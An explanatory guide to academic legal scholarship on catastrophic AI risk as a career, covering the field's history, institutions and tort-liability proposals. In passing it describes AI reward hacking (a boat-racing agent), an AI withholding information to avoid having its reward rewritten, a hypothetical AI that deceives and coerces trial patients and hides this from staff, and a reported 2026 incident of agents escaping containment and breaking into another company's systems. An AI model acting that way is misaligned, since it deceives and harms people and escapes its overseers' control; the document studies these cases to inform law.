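# Academic legal scholarship on catastrophic AI risk as a career path

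## What is legal scholarship on catastrophic AI risk, and how does legal academia work?

Legal scholarship on catastrophic AI risk is research into how law could prevent or limit harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) on the scale of mass death, lasting social collapse or human extinction. Such harm could result from misuse, accident or loss of control. Law professors in the United States do much of the work, and others do it in Israel and Britain and at a few research institutes. Several of its founders call the subject AI safety law.

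After a workshop in summer 2023, eight scholars described the field's scope in *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024). The paper focuses on large-scale harm to "human life, limb, and freedom", and lists bioterrorism, cyberattacks, warfare, mass surveillance and totalitarianism among its possible causes. On that definition, a surveillance state built with AI would count as such harm even if it killed nobody.

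Legal scholarship on catastrophic AI risk spans many areas of law, connected by the size of the harm at stake. Most legal writing on AI is about other topics, such as privacy, biased decisions on loans or jobs, copyright, and lawyers' own use of chatbots. Whether a company may copy newspaper articles to train a model, for example, is outside the field, even though a lot of money depends on the answer. The field does include whether rival AI companies would break antitrust law (the law against collusion between competitors) by agreeing to pause development, which Arbel and colleagues list as an open question. Their list has eleven headings, from international law to tax.

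The field's boundaries are loose, though. The same list includes a question about sharing the gains from AI fairly, which is not about catastrophe. University of Alabama School of Law's *AI Legal Studies*, the web page of an initiative that Yonathan Arbel leads, describes AI safety as the effort to make deployment safe, responsible and equitable, and "equitable" would cover much of the work on bias. A lawsuit over a single death can also produce the rule that later governs a disaster. The field has no body of law of its own, so it is probably best understood as a concern that people in many legal subjects share.

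Much of the work concerns the companies and people who build or use AI. Another branch uses legal rules, principles and methods to shape how AI systems themselves behave. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) call this legal alignment in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They offer it as a minimum standard for AI conduct and say it does not replace regulation of developers.

These risks seem less speculative than they did a few years ago, given what frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) can now do. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) collects some of the evidence up to the spring of 2026. On one standard programming test, AI systems went from 60 per cent of the human baseline to nearly 100 per cent in a year. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that one of its models had found thousands of serious security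 flaws across every major operating system and web browser. Attackers could use the same ability. Models also act as agents, planning and carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. By December 2026, newer models had improved in all these areas.

Law schools have begun to respond. In the autumn of 2025, Lawrence Lessig and Jack Goldsmith taught a Harvard course on the legal architecture for AI national security emergencies. The Berkman Klein Center's *We don't know what the risks are* (2026) describes the course as a look at whether current and future laws can cope. Harvard Law School's *Law for Large-Scale AI Risk* (2025) records that Arbel and Peter Salib gave students a lunchtime introduction to AI safety law in September 2025, with time for questions about careers. These scholars are not fringe figures, but interest at one rich law school is weak evidence about others.

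### Why its members think law has a distinctive role

Arbel and colleagues give several reasons why lawyers in particular should work on this. The first is that the central technical problem, alignment, resembles the principal-agent problem, which lawyers and economists have long studied. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. In the principal-agent problem, a principal (such as a client or a company's shareholders) hands a task to an agent (such as a lawyer or a manager) who knows more about the work and may want something different.

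Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield developed the comparison early, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Their example is a system that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing video game. OpenAI wanted the system to finish the race but rewarded it for points, and it learned to score well by circling the targets without ever finishing.

Contracts go wrong in the same way. A perfect contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world, and nobody can write one. People fail to foresee events, drafting takes time, and courts cannot verify some facts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract doesn't mention hurricanes, but neither party meant the seller to deliver if one destroyed the crop. Designers leave gaps in an AI system's reward for much the same reasons, so the two authors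 treat the resulting mismatch as routine and largely unavoidable. Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill in the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that AI researchers try to build systems that can draw on law and custom as people do.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the comparison to systems that act in the world. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which site to use, which customers to target and which sales methods to use. Under the American law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of someone else (the principal), human agents must interpret their instructions reasonably, infer what the principal wants, and sometimes go back and ask. They must also be honest and loyal to the principal and disclose any facts that matter to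 the job. Some of these duties are hard to apply to software. For instance, an agent must disclose what it knows, but researchers cannot yet reliably establish what an AI system "knows".

Kolt also explains where the analogy between AI systems and human agents fails. Employers control human agents through pay, supervision and the threat of punishment. Money, liberty and reputation do not by default motivate an AI system, and it may work too fast, and in too many copies, for anyone to supervise. Giving it money of its own to lose would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent. Incentives also do little to prevent the many AI failures that come from incompetence. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had earlier noted that human agents arrive with interests of their own, whereas an AI system gets its goal from its designer. They added that once the written goal departs from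 the intended one, the system may still act against the designer, for example by withholding information to keep anyone from rewriting its reward.

The comparison has caught on outside law, and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) traces it through several strands of technical work. It seems to describe the problem well but to be much less useful for solving it. Lawyers have long experience with vague instructions and divided loyalty, but legal deterrence works on people, which is why much of the scholarship applies it to the developers.

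*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) starts from what economists call a negative externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the transaction. A developer earns the revenue from a model, while strangers bear much of the risk that it helps terrorists build a biological weapon. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil points out that even a company whose staff would die in the catastrophe would bear only a small fraction of the total loss. The company therefore has a private incentive to take more risk than the rest of the world would accept.

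Tort law is one way to push that cost back. It is the law under which an injured person can sue whoever caused the injury, after a car crash or a botched operation for example. Four terms recur in the debate:

- **Negligence** is liability that requires proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, like a driver who was texting.
- **Strict liability** requires no such proof. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the cases of a neighbour's pet tiger and of rubble from blasting: the owner or blaster pays, however careful.
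- **Punitive damages** are money on top of the victim's loss, to punish or deter. American courts generally require malice or recklessness before they award them.
- An **uninsurable risk** is a risk of harm so large that no defendant or insurer could pay for it.

As Ramakrishnan reads current American law, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. These scholars disagree about whether it should stay that way. Uninsurable risk makes the dispute hard, because a company has little to fear from a judgment it could never pay, and nobody can sue after human extinction.

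Arbel and colleagues' remaining argument is that lawyers learn to design rules for complex systems whose behaviour is difficult to anticipate. The duty of reasonable care, for example, doesn't list what a driver must do, and a jury applies it afterwards to events that no legislator foresaw. Lawyers call that kind of control ex post (after the harm), and they call controls such as licences and mandatory tests ex ante (before it). Weil prefers to rely on ex post control because nobody yet knows which steps make a powerful model safe, and the threat of liability gives companies a reason to find out. Ramakrishnan replies, in effect, that it also gives them a reason not to look, or not to publish what they find. He urgently wants ex ante regulation as well.

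These claims deserve some skepticism because they come from law professors inviting other law professors to join them. Economists also study incentives, and engineers have long written safety rules under uncertainty. Lawyers' advantage is probably narrower than the founders suggest. They know which public body can issue a rule, whether a court would uphold it, and how a judge would read a vague phrase in a dispute between two well-funded parties. That knowledge is still useful for a problem that depends on controlling a few very rich companies.

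### What a law professor does

The American Bar Association (ABA), which accredits law schools in the United States, expects their full-time faculty to teach, advise students, produce scholarship and perform service. It lets each school define scholarship. Saint Louis University School of Law's *School of Law Workload Policy* (2026) lists the same core duties and defines service as work for the school, the university, the profession and the public. NYU Law describes the same job but calls service "university fellowship".

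Teaching often has little to do with a professor's research. Ryan Copus, one of the eight founders, teaches civil procedure, the rules for running a lawsuit. The dean usually makes the final decision on courses. According to Northwestern Law's *Teaching*, the school tries to consider a research-intensive professor's plans, and it generally expects full-time faculty to be available to teach for nine months of the year. Professors have far more freedom over what they write. The Association of American Law Schools (AALS) requires its member schools to protect academic freedom and tenure, which matters to anyone whose colleagues find catastrophic AI risk an eccentric topic.

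Legal scholars usually publish their research as long articles in law reviews, academic law journals that students usually run and edit in the United States. Ramakrishnan's article is about ninety pages long, and he presented it at faculty workshops at Yale and Cardozo before publishing it.

One of Ramakrishnan's hypothetical cases shows how the several kinds of legal research differ. A developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent, which malfunctions and defrauds a customer. A doctrinal scholar reads cases and statutes to work out what the law is and how judges might develop it. Ramakrishnan does this and finds that the customer would probably lose, because negligence law rarely protects people against purely financial loss; he then proposes a wider duty of care. Weil, who takes an economic approach, would look for the rule that leads the developer to spend the right amount on preventing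 the fraud, given what prevention costs. An empirical scholar would gather data, perhaps by counting how courts have decided such claims or by testing how often sales agents lie to customers. Kolt and colleagues want more tests of whether AI systems obey the law in realistic settings.

Philosophical work concerns the purpose of a legal rule, such as whether tort law exists to do justice between a customer and a developer or to reduce harm across society. Ramakrishnan believes that justice between the parties is at the core of tort law, but he mostly sets it aside in this article, partly because preventing harm plausibly outweighs it when the risk is as large as a biological catastrophe. As his article suggests, scholars freely combine these kinds of work. Kolt, for example, combines the economic theory of agency with legal doctrine and presents the combination as the main novelty of the article.

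### Professors, fellows and institute researchers

A tenured professor has a permanent job that the school can end only on narrow grounds. A tenure-track post can lead to tenure after a review of several years' work. Many future professors first take a temporary post as a law fellow or Visiting Assistant Professor (VAP), where they write the articles they will use to apply for tenure-track jobs. The biographies attached to Arbel and colleagues' agenda list one full professor, four associate professors, two assistant professors and one fellow. Some American law schools use the title of associate professor for people still on the tenure track, so rank alone does not show who has tenure.

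Outside law schools, "fellowship" can also mean a short research placement. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), an independent research institute, runs seasonal research fellowships for students and established experts. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* presents them as a way into AI law and policy. They do not put fellows on a tenure track, though some alumni have gone into academia and others into government and AI companies.

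A permanent researcher at an institute has no regular classes or prospect of tenure, and writes more directly for policymakers. In February 2026, LawAI published a research article, "Superintelligence and Law", and a commentary on what the Defense Production Act, a statute that gives the US president powers over industry, allows the government to do to Anthropic. The two careers can overlap. Gabriel Weil is an assistant professor at Touro University's law school and a non-resident senior fellow at LawAI, and also advises legislators, according to the Center for AI Policy's profile of him.

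## How did the field begin and grow?

Legal scholars wrote about catastrophe well before they wrote much about AI. In 2004 Richard Posner, a federal judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He thought lawyers knew too little science to deal with disasters on the scale of human extinction, and he applied cost-benefit analysis to four of them: asteroid impacts, accidents at particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. The method multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. A one-in-a-million chance each year of killing eight billion people equals an expected 8,000 deaths a year, so a government could justify spending a lot on prevention even though the disaster will almost certainly not happen in any voter's lifetime. Posner gave AI only a few pages, in which he raised the possibility that superintelligent robots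 would care as little about people as people do about chimpanzees.

In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, took up the harder problem of disasters whose probability nobody can estimate. He asked when a government should still pay to rule out the worst outcome, and why people ignore some terrible risks while overreacting to others. His main examples were terrorism and climate change. Later scholars could borrow a method from both books, but neither author gathered a group of lawyers to work on AI.

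A law school first received money for such a group in May 2017, when the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker, gave the UCLA School of Law $1,536,222 for work on advanced AI. According to Good Ventures' *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*, Edward Parson and Richard Re planned to hire two fellows for three years and hold workshops. Parson was known for his work on environmental policy, so the project also drew on older work about large-scale risk.

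### The Legal Priorities Project

LawAI came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out where their money or labour will do the most good. *Institute for Law and AI*, a page on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, traces the idea to an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in 2018. LawAI's own account begins in 2019, when Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez met at Harvard and launched what became LawAI as the Legal Priorities Project, with help from Cullen O'Keefe and another colleague. The project was announced publicly in August 2020, so some accounts give 2020 as the founding date.

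Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, provided the first two rounds of funding on the advice of Effective Giving, an organisation that guides donors. The founders considered setting up a centre at a leading American or British law school within two years, but the project remained independent.

In January 2021, ten of its researchers, including Winter and Schuett, published an agenda called *Legal Priorities Research*. They argued that legal scholars should choose their topics by importance and that few do. They selected AI, synthetic biology, the design of institutions, and research about legal research itself, with space governance and animal law as candidates for later. A professor following their advice to choose between an article on copyright exceptions and one on the control of engineered viruses would compare how much harm was at stake, how many people were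 already working on each problem, and whether law could make much difference.

Most law professors write about a puzzle in their own subject or a case that bothers them, and academic freedom protects that choice. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021), Winter stressed that the project wanted to use law to tackle the biggest problems in the world, rather than look for the biggest problems within law. His own ranking relied on longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future is a major moral priority. He added that scholars could reject longtermism and still rank research questions, as long as they were open about their assumptions.

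Evidence for the ranking was hard to get. Martínez and Winter surveyed legal academics about how well the law protects people who will live more than a century from now. On average, respondents put the current level of protection at roughly a third of what it should be. They also rated environmental law as better able to protect the far future than law as a whole, which makes little sense because environmental law is part of law. Winter suspected the conjunction fallacy, a known error in reasoning about probability. The survey is decent evidence that law professors sympathise with future people, but a poor guide to which legal research would help those people.

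By 2022 the Legal Priorities Project was a small research group with wide interests. It reported 6.1 full-time-equivalent staff that year, 3.6 of them in research, and spending of about $1.1 million. It brought 35 law students and graduates from 18 countries to Oxford for a week and co-hosted a conference on longtermism and law with a University of Hamburg scholar. It also ran a writing competition, with prizes of up to $30,000, on how cost-benefit analysis should treat catastrophic and existential risks, a question Posner had raised earlier. Daniel Farber and Michael Livermore, established scholars of environmental regulation, each won a second prize.

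About 300 people had joined the project's Law & Longtermism Network by the end of the year, but far fewer were ready to do the research. The project said its main bottleneck was a shortage of senior legal researchers who already knew about longtermism or existential risk, and it filled only one of the senior posts it had advertised.

### The turn to AI

In the same review, the Legal Priorities Project explained why it would concentrate on AI from 2023. Its researchers now expected very powerful AI sooner. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made law professors and officials more willing to listen, and specialists were beginning to agree on useful measures, such as safety tests and controls on computing power. The project would also give more attention to American law, since most of the leading AI companies were American.

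The project had two other reasons for moving away from longtermism. It found that legal academics and policymakers were less receptive to openly longtermist work after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's most prominent donors. The project also expected diminishing returns from further arguments for the legal protection of future generations. In its current account of its origins, LawAI doesn't mention FTX and says that its founders explored several problems and concluded that AI was the most important. That may well be true, but the project also moved away from longtermism partly because longtermism's reputation had been damaged.

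The organisation changed its name to LawAI a little later. According to the list of posts on the EA Forum, a researcher was still posting links to the old website on 28 November 2023, and the organisation was advertising its summer fellowship as LawAI by 7 February 2024.

Several lines of work ended or shrank. The project started no more major studies of how constitutions and other general rules could protect future generations, and it cut back on surveys of law professors. When the organisation became LawAI, it dropped pandemics and the design of institutions, which had been central to the 2021 agenda. It also dropped open-ended comparisons between problems, since it had settled on AI. Staff shifted effort from academic articles to short reports, because journal articles can take too long to reach officials who have decisions to make.

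In 2021, Winter leaned towards working through courts, arguing that future generations cannot vote and that other longtermists were already concentrating on legislatures. By 2025, however, LawAI was drafting model legislation and briefing congressional staff.

In return, the organisation gained a subject on which governments would soon need legal advice, and a purpose people could support without accepting longtermism. In 2022 it aimed to reduce existential risk and help future generations flourish. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* gives the organisation's aim as promoting "security, welfare, and the rule of law in the age of AI". The broader wording makes it harder to tell how much of the work concerns catastrophe. In 2025, for instance, LawAI's lawyers analysed whether a proposed ban on state AI laws complied with the Senate's rules for budget bills. The answer could affect state safety laws,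 but it would matter just as much to state legislators concerned about deepfakes.

### The 2023 workshop and CLAIR

While the Legal Priorities Project was narrowing its focus, another group was forming among American law professors. In August 2023, more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco. Their legal expertise ranged from contracts to constitutional law. The two groups overlapped from the beginning, since Noam Kolt, who later helped write the agenda that came out of the meeting, was already an affiliate of the Legal Priorities Project.

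According to Arbel and colleagues, the participants all expected AI to have profound effects on society, though they disagreed about how large the effects would be and how soon they would come. They also agreed that the benefits came with a danger of large-scale harm, which would probably grow unless governments regulated well, and that lawyers had a distinctive part to play in reducing that danger. A professor could accept all of this while thinking human extinction very unlikely, which probably helped people from such different subjects work together.

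Their list of open questions appeared in March 2024 on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. It contains 64 questions. Ten are general, such as when to regulate if nobody knows how fast AI will improve, and the other 54 fall under branches of law:

| Branch of law | Number of questions | One of the questions, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional and administrative law | 9 | If the government shuts down a dangerous model in an emergency, must it compensate the owner? |
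| National security and military law | 8 | Should export controls cover some kinds of AI? |
| International law | 6 | Could agreements among many countries slow an AI race? |
| Private law | 6 | Who should be liable when an AI system with no human user causes harm? |
| Tax law | 5 | How should governments tax AI companies to get a desirable pace of development? |
| Criminal law and procedure | 4 | How far may the government investigate a company it suspects of dangerous development? |
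| Political economy | 4 | How far can the public trust AI companies to regulate themselves? |
| Corporate law and financial regulation | 4 | How does limited liability, which caps what shareholders can lose, affect the release of dangerous systems? |
| Antitrust law | 3 | Would AI be easier to regulate if fewer companies made it? |
| Intellectual property law | 3 | How much protection should AI companies' trade secrets get? |
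| Environmental law | 2 | Who should be liable when an autonomous AI system damages the environment? |

The 2021 agenda by Winter and his co-authors had asked legal scholars to compare problems and move to the most important ones, but the list by Arbel and colleagues organised questions by legal subject without ranking them by importance. A tax professor could contribute without giving up tax law. That suited people whose jobs depended on their standing in an established subject, but it also meant that nobody had to say whether the tax questions mattered as much as the ones about military AI.

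Along with the list, the group announced the new Center for Law and AI Risk (CLAIR), where scholars could discuss drafts and exchange ideas. The Center for AI Safety offered computing power and other technical help to legal scholars who needed it.

Some of the workshop's participants had already tried to get the subject into a prestigious journal. Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Kevin Frazier wanted a leading law review to hold a symposium, meaning an event with a set of published articles on one theme. They asked for the travel costs in *Funding a consortium of legal scholars and academics doing AI safety*, a proposal on the charity funding platform Manifund. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, supported the request and argued that a symposium at a top review would greatly raise the subject's prestige, though he admitted that the reviews might not be interested. Manifund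 then ran out of money for the grant after a rush of year-end requests.

CLAIR's later activities are harder to follow than LawAI's, and its membership and spending figures appear to be unpublished. It is a network of people with other jobs. Salib, its executive co-director, is an assistant professor at the University of Houston. Forethought's *Peter Salib*, a profile by a research organisation that he also works with, adds that he advises the Center for AI Safety and is a visiting senior fellow at LawAI. Salib alone has ties to four organisations in the field, so the number of institutions overstates how many people are in it.

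### How large is the field now?

LawAI's own figures show the fastest growth:

| | 2022 (as the Legal Priorities Project) | 2025 (as LawAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Equivalent of 6.1 full-time | 28 at the end of the year, up from 20 |
| Spending | About $1.1 million | $5.1 million |
| Attendance at main events | About 65 at two events | More than 200 at three events |

The staff figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2022 figure is in full-time equivalents and the 2025 figure is a headcount. Spending grew more than fourfold, and about 71 per cent of the 2025 total went on staff. LawAI planned to increase its staff by another half in 2026, which would bring it to about 42 people.

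This work depends on donors. In 2022 the Legal Priorities Project relied mainly on large grantmakers within effective altruism and wanted to rely on them less. LawAI now says its supporters are foundations and individuals. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommends LawAI to donors.

The three main events of 2025 had different audiences. The Summer Institute on Law and AI brought students, professionals and academics to Virginia for five days, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the speakers. A four-day forum in Cambridge covered European AI law. A workshop on law-following AI (agents designed to refuse to break the law), also in Cambridge, brought together more than forty scholars from law, computer science and related subjects, according to LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). LawAI continued the series with its *Workshop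 on Law-Following AI 2026*, co-hosted with Cambridge University's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and held its *Summer Institute on Law and AI 2026* in July.

For anyone considering an academic career, the number of permanent university posts is a better measure, and it is much smaller. LawAI's 2025 lists of staff and affiliates include ten assistant, associate or full professors of law, eight in the United States, one in Britain and one in Israel. Ryan Copus and Matthew Tokson, the two other professors who signed the 2024 list, and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale bring the total to 13.

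Only about five of the 13 seem to work mainly on large-scale AI risk, judging by how they or their institutions describe their research and leadership roles:

- **Peter Salib** (Houston) studies how law can reduce catastrophic and existential risk from AI.
- **Gabriel Weil** (Touro) studies liability as a way to reduce catastrophic AI risk, according to the Center for AI Policy.
- **Christoph Winter** (Cambridge) directs LawAI.
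- **Noam Kolt** (Hebrew University) runs a laboratory on the governance of AI.
- **Yonathan Arbel** led an initiative focused on AI safety at the University of Alabama School of Law.

The other eight have written on the subject or joined its organisations, but most of them have also done substantial work on other subjects. Tokson, for instance, writes about the Fourth Amendment, which limits police searches. The count excludes fellows such as Frazier but includes Winter, although Cambridge has no American-style tenure track.

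Five is probably too low. The count starts from people connected with LawAI or the 2023 workshop, so it would miss a professor who works on the subject independently, and it relies on short profiles that may be out of date. Including Kolt and Arbel is also debatable, because "governance" and "safety" both cover more than catastrophe. But even three times that number would be a tiny fraction of the thousands of full-time professors at American law schools.

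A larger group outside this core contributes occasionally. The workshop proceedings (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) have 32 authors, including Mihailis Diamantis of the University of Iowa, best known for his work on corporate crime. The 2026 paper by Kolt and colleagues has 17, including two well-known Harvard law professors, Noah Feldman and Jonathan Zittrain. Signing a joint paper takes much less commitment than building a career on its subject, so these names are better evidence that the field is respectable than that it offers jobs.

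Events in 2026 gave lawyers outside the field a reason to pay attention. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the restricted environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI then held a discussion of containment failures with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and a member of Congress gave the opening speech. In September, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh is a former dean of Yale Law School and was the State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama. In November, the breach was also the subject of a forum at Harvard (Harvard Law Today, *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?*, 2026). Practising lawyers are interested too. *What I learnt co-leading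 an AI Safety bootcamp* (Hernandez, 2026) describes a five-day residential course in England for 19 senior legal, governance and risk professionals, most of them new to AI safety.

Nobody appears to have published a yearly count of law review articles on catastrophic AI risk, which would be the most direct measure of the scholarship. LawAI reports more than 30 publications in 2025, but that total includes reports and commentary as well as research articles, and many of the topics are only loosely connected to catastrophe. Anyone counting would first have to decide which articles belong, and two careful researchers could easily disagree about, say, an article on insurance for self-driving cars.

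## What do these scholars say about liability for catastrophic harm?

Weil (2024) makes the field's main proposal on liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. If an AI system causes a fairly small accident that could easily have become a disaster, he wants the developer to pay for the risk of the disaster as well as for the accident. Ramakrishnan, his most thorough critic, lists a later version of the article as forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027.

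Weil starts from the externality described earlier and reasons that developers would take more care if they expected to pay for all the harm they might cause. He argues that they don't expect this under current American law, because negligence law does not cover many dangerous releases and nobody can collect damages after a true catastrophe.

### What negligence misses

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff normally has to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. Suppose a company tests a model by every known method and releases it. The model shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". If the shutdown was one of these failures, the patient's family loses because it can't name a precaution the company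 should have taken.

A careless company may also escape liability, because the family must show that the carelessness caused the death. If the company skipped a safety test, the family must show that the test would have caught the fault, which is hard when nobody can trace how the model reached its decision. Weil argues that negligence liability also does little to encourage new safety research, because a developer can meet the standard of reasonable care by adopting well-established practices.

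He would therefore treat the training and release of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, the category of strict liability that already covers blasting. The family would then only have to prove that the model caused the death.

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence covers more cases than Weil allows, because a court can find that releasing a product at all was careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions. Courts also relax the rules on causation when those rules would defeat a class of deserving plaintiffs. If a company fails to warn of a danger,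 for example, judges often presume that the victim would have heeded a warning.

He would go further for clear malfunctions. If a chatbot urges a teenager to kill himself, for example, the jury could infer carelessness from that alone, and under a stronger version of the rule the developer would have to prove it had been careful. The result in such cases would be close to strict liability.

The two professors disagree more about misuse. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a beginner uses the lessons to rob a crypto wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would be liable, a result he thinks almost every court would reject. Weil's category is narrower, covering only abnormal danger, but Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could define its limits. A model that attacks a power grid unaided seems to qualify, while one that finds flaws in complicated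 code may or may not. To decide, a judge would have to consider how large the risk was and whether the developer had a good reason to take it, which courts already do in negligence cases.

Ramakrishnan finds that scholars who want to replace negligence significantly outnumber those who, like him, defend it, although much of that writing predates today's general-purpose models. His account of what courts could do is convincing, but no one knows yet whether they will do it for a frontier model, since the first large group of lawsuits is recent and concerns chatbots and suicide.

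### Damages for a disaster that did not happen

Neither rule deals with uninsurable risk. A disaster that kills a million people might leave the courts intact and still bankrupt the developer long before it had compensated the victims. Weil said in his AXRP interview that insurance policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion, whereas his paper assumed a limit of $1 trillion.

Weil would make developers pay before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages in near-miss cases. He defines a near miss as a harm that the developer can afford to pay for and that happened in a way that suggests it could have been much worse. He gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from the staff. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that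 using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected loss from the catastrophe is therefore $2 billion. Divided among the patients, that gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

The general formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post addressed to the people whose help he would need:

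**S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)**

- **S** is the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives.
- **N** is the expected uninsurable harm: the chance of each disaster too large to pay for, multiplied by its size, and added up.
- **CP** is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation.
- **CT** is the total harm of the payable kind that the developer's conduct could be expected to cause.
- **EP** is an elasticity. It measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1; if they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10 per cent, it is 0.2.
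- **EA** is the average of that elasticity over all the payable harms.

Because of the last fraction, plaintiffs receive more when their injuries reveal more about the larger danger. Suppose a system does equal harm to two people, deceiving one and mistyping the other's invoice. If the elasticity is 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the typing error, the deceived plaintiff receives five times as much in punitive damages.

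The formula also has a useful effect on incentives, because a developer can lower its expected bill for punitive damages only by reducing N. If it made near misses rarer without making the catastrophe less likely, CT would fall, each remaining near miss would cost more, and the expected bill would stay the same.

Estimating N is the hard part. Weil suggests testing how likely a model is to be capable of each route to catastrophe, and how likely it is to take that route if it can. Multiplying the two probabilities by the harm for each route, then adding up the results, gives a minimum because some routes will be missing from the list.

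### When near misses are too rare

The damages needed to make a developer bear the expected loss from a catastrophe depend on how often near misses happen. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, so the expected loss is $100 million. Suppose also that the only related accident whose harm the developer could pay for has a 1-in-100 chance of happening. If the developer must pay $10 billion whenever that accident happens, it pays $100 million on average, which equals the expected loss. If the accident has only a 1-in-10,000 chance, the award must be $1 trillion, and no court could collect it.

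The table shows what happens if the developer, with its insurer, can pay at most $10 billion.

| Chance of a near miss | Award needed | What the developer pays on average | Share of the expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $1 billion | $100 million | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $100 million | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $10 million | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $1 million | 1% |

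When the chance of a near miss is below 1 in 100, the developer also gains by making near misses rarer, even if the catastrophe stays just as likely. The awards have already reached the most it can pay, so fewer near misses mean fewer payments.

These figures depend on reading CT as the harm a developer could have expected in advance. Suppose the near miss injures one person and costs her $50 million. If the chance of this was 1 in 100, CT is $500,000, CP ÷ CT is 100, and the award is $10 billion. But in the same post Weil describes CT as the harm the system has actually done. On that reading, CP ÷ CT is 1 and the award is only $100 million, so the developer bears 1 per cent of the risk it created. The clinical trial example has the same problem, because its $2 billion is enough only if the near miss was certain to happen. If the chance was 1 in 10, the award should have been $20 billion,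 which is already more than current insurance would cover.

The scheme is even harder to apply to extinction. Weil uses a 1-in-a-million chance of extinction as an illustration. The host of AXRP says American regulators value a life at about $10 million, which puts eight billion lives at $80 quadrillion. One millionth of that is $80 billion, eight times the largest insurance policies, even assuming a near miss is certain and ignoring future generations.

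Weil concedes part of this. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he accepts that his punitive damages would not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce "warning shots", his other term for near misses. In his Lawfare essay, he adds that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms may do little about large ones. He sees no strong reason to think either problem is likely.

Near misses do happen, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 caused roughly the kind of limited harm Weil has in mind. But AI systems that can hide their aims until they can do more damage are among the most dangerous, and they will produce few near misses. Weil's scheme therefore seems better suited to careless releases and misuse, which probably cause small accidents before large ones, than to a sudden loss of control.

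### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company could release a model only if an insurer sold it a policy it could afford or investors put up enough capital to cover the risk. The insurer might be more cautious than the developer, and the developer would start paying for the risk before any accident. The Berkman Klein Center's notice for a talk he gave in February 2026, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), still presents strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages as a single package.

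Insurance would help with executives who underrate the danger, but it wouldn't solve the problem of rare near misses. An insurer pays only for successful claims, and only up to the policy limit. In the example above, $10 billion of cover against a 1-in-10,000 accident would cost about $1 million plus the insurer's margin, although the expected loss to the world is $100 million.

LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a Californian policy report, argues that insurance alone will probably fail to make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause. A company that courts will never hold liable has little reason to buy insurance, and its insurer has little reason to inspect its safety measures.

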